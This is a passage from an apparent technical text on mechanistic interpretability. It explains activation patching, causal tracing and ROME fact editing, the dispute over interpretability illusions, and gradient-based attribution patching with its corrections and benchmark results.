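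Some of these choices follow from the claim being tested. If the claim is that a circuit consists of specific connections, the test should ablate connections. In other cases no choice is correct in general, because the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny compiled transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes the positions and breaks the model, so by this test the connection belongs to the circuit. In GPT-2, zero ablation would likewise include the parts that make the model predict a name as the next word, while mean ablation would leave them out.

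### The scope of a patching result

A patching result supports a causal claim about one component, one metric and the inputs tested. For L9H9, the claim is that replacing its output with the one from a sentence with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by 0.294 on average. The result doesn't show that L9H9 is unimportant, and it doesn't support claims about other kinds of sentence. Averages can also mislead about single cases. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the denoising effect varied between pairs by more than its average size. An engineer who wants to explain a particular error should therefore patch the input that caused it.

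A circuit can still suggest where a model will fail. Since this one relies on finding the repeated name, Wang and colleagues tried repeating both names. They inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the one that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. The circuit also doesn't fully explain the errors, because the S-Inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" too, which the original sentences didn't contain.

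## Locating and editing facts in language models

If patching can show which components produce an answer, changing the weights of those components might correct a wrong answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, editing facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. Their edits worked well, but later experiments showed that the patching results did little to explain why.

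### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of denoising. On a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" much less likely. The experimenter then restores the residual stream at one token and one layer to its clean value. The score for that token and layer is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, a harsher corruption than replacing a name.

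"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state to its value from the noise-free run helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15.

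At this second place, restoring only the outputs of feed-forward networks (also called MLPs) recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers also restored early states while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, so the information there has to pass through later feed-forward networks to influence the answer.

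Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add its known properties to the residual stream. Attention heads in higher layers then copy these properties to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting one fact with ROME

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one layer. A feed-forward network first computes the activations of its hidden neurons, and a matrix W then maps these back to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k\* is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random opening texts. The new value v\* comes from gradient descent, which searches for an output that makes the model say "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The edited matrix is

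W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C records how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, on ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The change is a column vector times a row vector, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

Suppose W has the single row (3, 1), positive outputs favour Seattle and negative ones favour Paris. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), so the output is 3. To change the output to −5 when C is the identity matrix, ROME adds (−8, 0) to W, which gives W′ = (−5, 1). A subject with the key (0, 1) still gets an output of 1. But the output for a subject with the key (0.5, 1) goes from 2.5 to −1.5, so the edit would move that subject to Paris as well. Including C reduces such side effects by steering the change away from directions that other keys often use.

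In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100 per cent of edited statements and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was still more likely in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Ordinary training on the new fact, limited to one layer, scored 100 and 87.9 per cent on the first two tests but only 40.4 per cent on the third. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

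Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. This matched the tracing results, and Meng and colleagues took it as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Does tracing predict which edits succeed?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, but if tracing locates an individual fact, it should also predict where an edit to that fact will work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, completed correctly. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

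The researchers used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.95, for example, the score is 0.93/0.98, or 95 per cent. To score tracing, they restored five adjacent feed-forward layers and measured the share of the lost probability that this recovered.

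They then calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

After accounting for which layer is edited, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1 per cent of the variance in edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (correlation −0.13).

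Tracing had little variation to explain in these figures, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every tested layer except the last. The choice of layer may matter largely because edits to the last layer work badly. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these experiments the layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, so tracing could have explained much more, but it never added more than 3.2 per cent. It added the most on an artificial task that forced the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the same input that tracing uses.

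The result held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a method that located facts by setting activations to zero. All the tests used short English statements and models no larger than GPT-J.

### From restoring an answer to editing a weight

The case for editing where tracing peaks has four steps:

1. Restoring an activation brings back the right answer.
2. The activation therefore carries information about the fact.
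3. The feed-forward network at that layer therefore retrieves the fact from its weights.
4. Those weights are therefore the best place to change the fact.

Meng and colleagues measured the first step directly, and the second follows for the prompts they tested. The third needs more evidence, because an activation can carry information that earlier layers retrieved. Their experiment with corrupted feed-forward outputs supports the third step on average, but not for each fact. Restoring several layers at once also makes it hard to tell which layer matters.

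The fourth step fails because it assumes that an edit works better where the fact is located than elsewhere, and Hase and colleagues found almost no evidence of this. One likely reason is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit to one layer can override what another contributes. If layers 16 to 20 add 6 to the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", an edit to layer 5 that leads to a contribution of −15 to that difference will make the model answer "Paris".

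A successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the layer held the fact. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit should succeed in any of those layers, including ones that never held the fact.

Hase and colleagues object to using tracing to choose a layer to edit, but they don't reject it as a way to study how information moves through the model. Tracing helped to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better at that token than at others.

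### A patch through a dormant direction

Editing can work in the wrong layer, and so can patching. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation along a single direction and leave the rest alone. Researchers use such patches because a network often represents a feature as a direction that involves many neurons. If v is a vector of length 1 along that direction, patching from run A into run B gives

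patched = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v.

Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and −1 for one about the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it, so it is causally disconnected. A positive second coordinate would make later layers favor "Paris" and a negative one would make them favor "Rome", but this coordinate is 0 for both sentences, so it is dormant. The layer therefore doesn't affect which city the model names.

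The experimenter now patches from the Colosseum, (−1, 0), into the Eiffel Tower, (1, 0), in different ways:

| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | None |
| Diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | Rome |

In the last row, the two activations differ by −√2 along the diagonal, so the patch adds −√2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, −1). The difference between the sentences comes from the disconnected coordinate, but patching along the diagonal also changes the dormant coordinate. The model then answers "Rome", so the experimenter appears to have found where it represents the city.

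A feed-forward network's hidden activations can change in many directions without affecting its output. In the smallest GPT-2, each of these networks has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Here the patch was meant to make the model act as if the two names were in the opposite order, and so output the wrong one. They trained one direction in the feed-forward network of layer 8, which is outside the known circuit, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

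| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

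A fall of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation slightly favours the right name.

As a control, the researchers trained a direction on the activations of a feed-forward network with random weights and added the resulting change to the real network's output. The effect was larger than with the trained weights, so success at this task is weak evidence of what the trained network had learned.

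Makelov and colleagues present the residual-stream direction as a success because it keeps most of its effect without the disconnected part, defined here as the part that has no effect on the Name Movers' queries. The S-Inhibition heads, already known to signal the repeated name's position, write to this direction, and their contributions to it change with the order of the names. A direction computed without DAS, from the gradients of the Name Movers' attention scores, also reversed 45.1 per cent of answers. All information from earlier layers at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no component there can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking them against other evidence.

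### The link to rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues also fitted directions to 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along these directions often changed the model's answer for one fact to the answer for the other. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and replacing the whole feed-forward activation did almost nothing.

They then proved that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit. If u_A is the activation for the fact to change and u_B the one for the other fact, the edit is

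W′ = W + abᵀ, with a = ((u_B − u_A) · v) Wv and b · u_A = 1.

At that token, the edited matrix gives the same output as the patch. In the two-coordinate example, W is (0, 1) because only the second coordinate affects the output. The formula gives a = −1, and b can be (1, 0), so W′ = (−1, 1). The Eiffel Tower's activation (1, 0) now produces −1, which favors "Rome", although the layer never stored the tower's location. The edit connected the coordinate that identifies the subject to the output. It also makes the Colosseum's activation favor "Paris", but a real layer has thousands of dimensions, so ROME can avoid such damage much more easily.

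On the 40 pairs, the edits changed the answers about as often as the patches did. This may explain the result of Hase and colleagues, since an edit only needs a layer where the subject is recognisable and whose output can influence the answer. It doesn't show that every ROME edit works this way.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the feed-forward direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They helped to develop DAS, and Geiger is also an author of the 2024 version of the paper they criticise.

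Their main objection is that the test, which removes the disconnected part and checks whether the effect shrinks, can reject a correct explanation. Their example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes from the third value. Patching that value from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8, so the correct explanation would be classified as an illusion under this test.

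The same test gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the correct direction looks worse. Wu and colleagues add that rescaling the remainder to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, rescaling makes it smaller, since patching along the rescaled remainder gives 5. The result is 5 for both directions, so the test still can't distinguish them.

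This is a good reason not to rely on that test alone. It doesn't weaken the other evidence about layer 8, which is that replacing the whole activation has no useful effect and that random weights work just as well. A whole-activation patch could also fail because the layer contains two real signals that cancel each other out. In the first version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) considered this possibility but thought it implausible that nearly every feed-forward network between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

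Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that reverses only 4 per cent of answers is a failed search rather than a misleading success. Their own DAS studies routinely reach much higher rates, such as 85 per cent. The fall in logit difference can also exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a task, so changing one may move the logits without reversing the answer.

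The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The experiment fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may have learned only to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. The 2024 version of the paper acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Testing on new facts is therefore a useful check for engineers, whatever the effect should be called.

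### Activations outside their normal range

The diagonal patch produced (0, −1), an activation that neither sentence produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, √2 from its center. The paper proves that patching single coordinates can produce activations outside the natural range when that range is any convex shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

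Three methods tested in language models, including distributed alignment search (DAS), each produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural ones did from each other.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. Adding a change v to an activation h is harmless to a claim about a layer's output if the next matrix W maps v to zero, because then W(h + v) = Wh. The change is harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's terms, if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use and the researcher takes the result as evidence about the normal mechanism.

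Their example of harm uses a ReLU that computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One ReLU unit outputs 0 for all four. A common way to turn a B activation into an A activation is to add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the ReLU unit outputs 0.5. The small network predicts class A when its units' outputs have a positive total, and the other units output 0 here. The patch therefore gives the expected answer entirely through a unit that outputs 0 for every natural example of A.

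An unusual activation can also seem harmless on the prompts tested but change the answer in another context. Grant and colleagues suggest reporting how far patches move activations and testing them in several contexts. They also added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy, but hidden pathways could still remain. They say they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

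### Flagging unusual patches

One way to detect unusual activations is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation a lies from the average μ relative to the normal spread:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a patch moves both 0.5 from their averages. Then D = √(0.5² + 5²) ≈ 5.02, almost entirely because of the second coordinate, for which 0.5 is five standard deviations.

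*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers. It estimates μ and Σ from normal runs and flags a patch if D is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise.

Both thresholds must be set carefully. For normally distributed activations, the average of D² equals the number of dimensions, so a typical activation with 768 dimensions has a D of about 28. A limit of 2 would flag almost everything unless the software first reduced the activations to a few dimensions. It is safer to set the limit using natural activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ. The label is also unreliable, because an engineer would expect patching the right component to have a large effect, and an unusual activation may still act through the normal mechanism.

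Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such flags against a known answer. In a small artificial network, a Mahalanobis distance threshold low enough to catch 90 per cent of harmful patches also flagged 99.6 per cent of patches that later layers ignored. They then planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which patches had relied on them.

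Each detector's score was how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.32 and 0.82 depending on the setting. Distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than guessing in every model on a task about "he" and "she".

The alternative is to check the layers after the patch. This check restricts each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, which is what it is designed to detect. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

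DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways. When these pathways affected individual neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on the "he" and "she" task depended mainly on them. Natural pathways of this kind seem rarer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. But in an unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion weights, about 30 per cent of DAS's successes at matching verbs to subjects relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred it from the main directions at the last token.

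## Estimating patching effects with gradients

Patching each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. Larger models and finer searches need far more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and activation patching needs a separate run for each one. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda) proposed using gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

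### A straight-line estimate

Let M(a) be the model's score, such as a logit difference, as a function of one activation a, with everything else about the input fixed. Patching changes a by δ. A Taylor expansion writes the true effect as

M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a)δ + ½M″(a)δ² + …

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the gradient times the change in activation. For a vector, this is a dot product.

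One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass on the run to be patched gives every gradient. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates that it is 30,000 times faster.

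The estimate is inaccurate when the score curves between the two activations. Suppose M(a) = a², a = 1 and δ = 2. The true effect is 3² − 1² = 8. The gradient is 2a = 2, so the estimate is 2 · 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, which accounts for the difference. In the other direction, from 3 back to 1, the gradient is 6 and the estimate is −12 instead of −8. The size of the estimated effect therefore depends on which run the gradient comes from.

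Nanda found that the estimate works decently for small parts of the model, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream. He recommends it for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for individual connections between components and found a fairly weak relation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots. When the direction in an instruction was changed, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but the real effect was negative.

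### Flat gradients and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One occurs when the attention softmax is saturated. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's, so its attention weight is 0.998. A patch that lowers the first score by 8 reduces the weight to 0.119, a fall of 0.88. Attribution patching multiplies the change in score by the softmax's slope at the starting point, which is only 0.0025, so it estimates a fall of 0.02.

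To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other problem is cancellation. If a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. An 11 per cent error in the indirect effect turns −9 into −10, and the estimate becomes 0. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 10, so the average is no longer 0.

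Kramár and colleagues tested both remedies, together called AtP*, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Even plain attribution patching needed less computation to find the most important components than the other shortcuts they tried, such as patching random groups of components. On attention components in the largest model, most of the further improvement came from recomputing the softmax. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged effects over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

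*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a softmax problem that affects both gradients and real patching. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the score of either of the first two tokens moves attention to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The gradient and the effect of patching either score alone are therefore both zero. The paper's method, GIM, computes the softmax's gradient as if the attention were spread more evenly, to approximate the effect of changing several scores together.

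GIM also corrects double counting. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which can both depend on the same activation X. If the query is 4X, the key is 5X and X = 3, the score is 12 · 15 = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient is 120, which gives an estimate of 3 · 120 = 360. GIM halves such gradients, which gives the correct estimate of 180 here but is not exact in general. If the patch lowers X to 1 instead, the score falls by 160, while the plain estimate is 240 and the halved one is 120.

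### Averaging gradients along the path

Integrated gradients, the method that earlier sections applied to pixels, also works for patching. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, score the connection from component u to component v as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u, zᵥ is the input to v, and L is the loss. They compute the gradients on m blends of the clean and corrupted token vectors, and found five blends sufficient. On the a² example, averaging the gradient at five points from 2.6 down to 1 gives an estimate of 7.2, much closer to 8 than the original 4. The gradient at the midpoint, a = 2, gives exactly 8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise found that midpoint gradients came closer to real patching effects than gradients at the starting point.

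Hanna and colleagues, who call this method EAP-IG, compared it with plain attribution patching on six tasks in the smallest GPT-2, which has 32,491 connections. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful on every task, though real patching sometimes found even more faithful ones. The researchers also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still be unfaithful, so measuring overlap is a poor substitute for running the circuit to test its faithfulness.

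Blending whole inputs changes every component at once, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of patching one component while the others stay fixed. The circuits it finds can also change markedly when the prompts are paraphrased, according to research cited in *Certified Circuits* (2026).

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set out to measure and correct the error itself. For a vector of activations, the terms that attribution patching leaves out are

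½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the length of δ, so for small patches the first term dominates.

They argue that this term mostly reflects how the layers after the patched component respond, not the component's own non-linearity. To test this, they patched the input to a neuron's activation function f and compared the curvature of f with that of the final score. Across three model families, the score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the curvature of f alone gave errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

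The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the correlation could be low even if f caused much of the error. By the chain rule, f contributes f″ times the gradient at the neuron's output to the score's curvature, and that gradient differs between neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 per cent for patches before the activation function and 4.3 per cent for patches after it, which suggests that f causes most of the error for neurons. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure neurons after the function, because real patching gives the same result at either point. Zhang and Wang patch the outputs of attention heads, so any non-linearity that causes error in their estimates must be downstream of the head.

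### The Hessian-vector correction

Zhang and Wang add the missing second-order term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

A vector of 768 activations has a Hessian with 589,824 entries, but the correction uses only the product Hδ. One backward pass gives the gradient g, and a second, through the single number g · δ, gives Hδ. In the a² example, g · δ = 2a · 2 = 4a, whose derivative is 4. Multiplying by δ gives 8, and half of that is the missing 4. On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

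When δ is large, the remainder matters too and the correction can overshoot. A multi-step version splits the patch into K equal steps and corrects each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
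|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The multi-step correction works very well for name completion in four of the five models tested, including two not shown here. The exception is Pythia-410M, where a single correction doubles the error and five steps remove only a fifth of it. On facts, where the corruption replaced one token with a random one, errors stay large in every model. Integrated gradients did no better on facts in Gemma-2-2B. Its error was 40.6 per cent with ten steps along each head's own path, although the method should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows.

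A single correction lowered the median error across all heads, including the many with small effects, by 72 to 90 per cent. The table is a better guide to the few heads with large effects, which engineers usually care more about.

In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of L4H11, a head in the known name-completion circuit. The head's real effect is 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Over all 144 heads, though, the correction left the agreement between estimated and real rankings almost unchanged (Kendall's τ was 0.568 before and 0.567 after).

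### A score for doubtful estimates

The second-order term can also warn that an estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides its size by that of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

Despite the score's name, a high value is a bad sign. In the a² example, R = 4/4 = 1, so the omitted term is as large as the estimate. For L4H11, R was 1.32.

On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which components to check than for deciding which estimates are wrong. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only heads with a score of at least 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28 per cent of the computation.

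### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. It covers name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models with up to 8 billion weights. Each method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes from the top of the ranking. It replaces all activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones and computes

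f = (circuit's score − score with everything corrupted) / (full model's score − score with everything corrupted).

CPR is the area under f across circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD is the area between f and 1, and 0 is best. If f were 1.3 at every size, CPR would be 1.3 and CMD would be 0.3. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can therefore improve CPR while making the circuit behave less like the full model.

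The table gives some of the CMD results.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Llama-3.1, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

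EAP-IG was the best method on average by both measures. Scoring whole components did badly, probably because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. Real patching also did badly on Qwen-2.5, which is surprising because the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when the benchmark corrupts thousands at once.

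Later methods improved some scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one team that averaged the scores of several methods and raised CPR for names in GPT-2 from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data, and matched or improved on the best earlier CMD in several settings. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, its CMD was much worse, at 0.45 against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction beat both attribution patching and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings they tested.

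Edin and colleagues report the best average CPR for GIM. But Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the real effects of patching single heads significantly worse than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. Both results can hold because GIM aims to predict joint effects. A high rank on the benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a method's individual scores are accurate.

### Screening, flagging and patching

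Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score and correcting only these. An engineer should also patch a component before drawing conclusions about it. Patching quickly exposes components that only seemed important, but it misses important ones that the screening ranked too low to be patched. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect any of them is likely to have.

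Real patches can also improve the estimates for other components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of neurons from across the range of estimates, takes the median error and adds it to every unpatched estimate. If five errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, it adds 0.03. It uses the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

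In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 patches for the 14,336 neurons in each layer, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because the error on name completion nearly doubled when the researchers took the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead. Corrections learned from earlier prompts lowered the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on facts, but raised it by 52 per cent on name completion in one Qwen model.

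Better estimates don't remove the limits of patching itself. The results still depend on the choice of corrupted prompt and metric, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, and backup heads and interactions between components can hide a cause.

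## Diagnosing faults in recent models

The name-completion experiments used a task that GPT-2 nearly always gets right, but an engineer usually starts from a wrong answer and may have no successful run of the same prompt to compare it with. Researchers have recently tried to diagnose models that miscount letters, robots that seem to ignore their instructions, and a model that became harmful after training on bad advice.

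### Miscounted letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33 per cent, and most models did little better. The base Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, while Llama gave all three answers about equally often.

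One possible cause of letter-counting errors is that the models process tokens rather than individual letters. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes to read the letter count from the activations at a word's last token. No word appeared in both the training and the test set, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising words. They were right more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, and could read the count even when the model's answer was wrong. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 per cent, so some of the information doesn't reach that position.

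Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream of an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. On prompts that the models answered wrongly, they tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 9 percentage points in the last layer's attention heads and another 8 in its feed-forward network. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward network. The researchers concluded that the models work out the count in early layers and suppress it in late ones.

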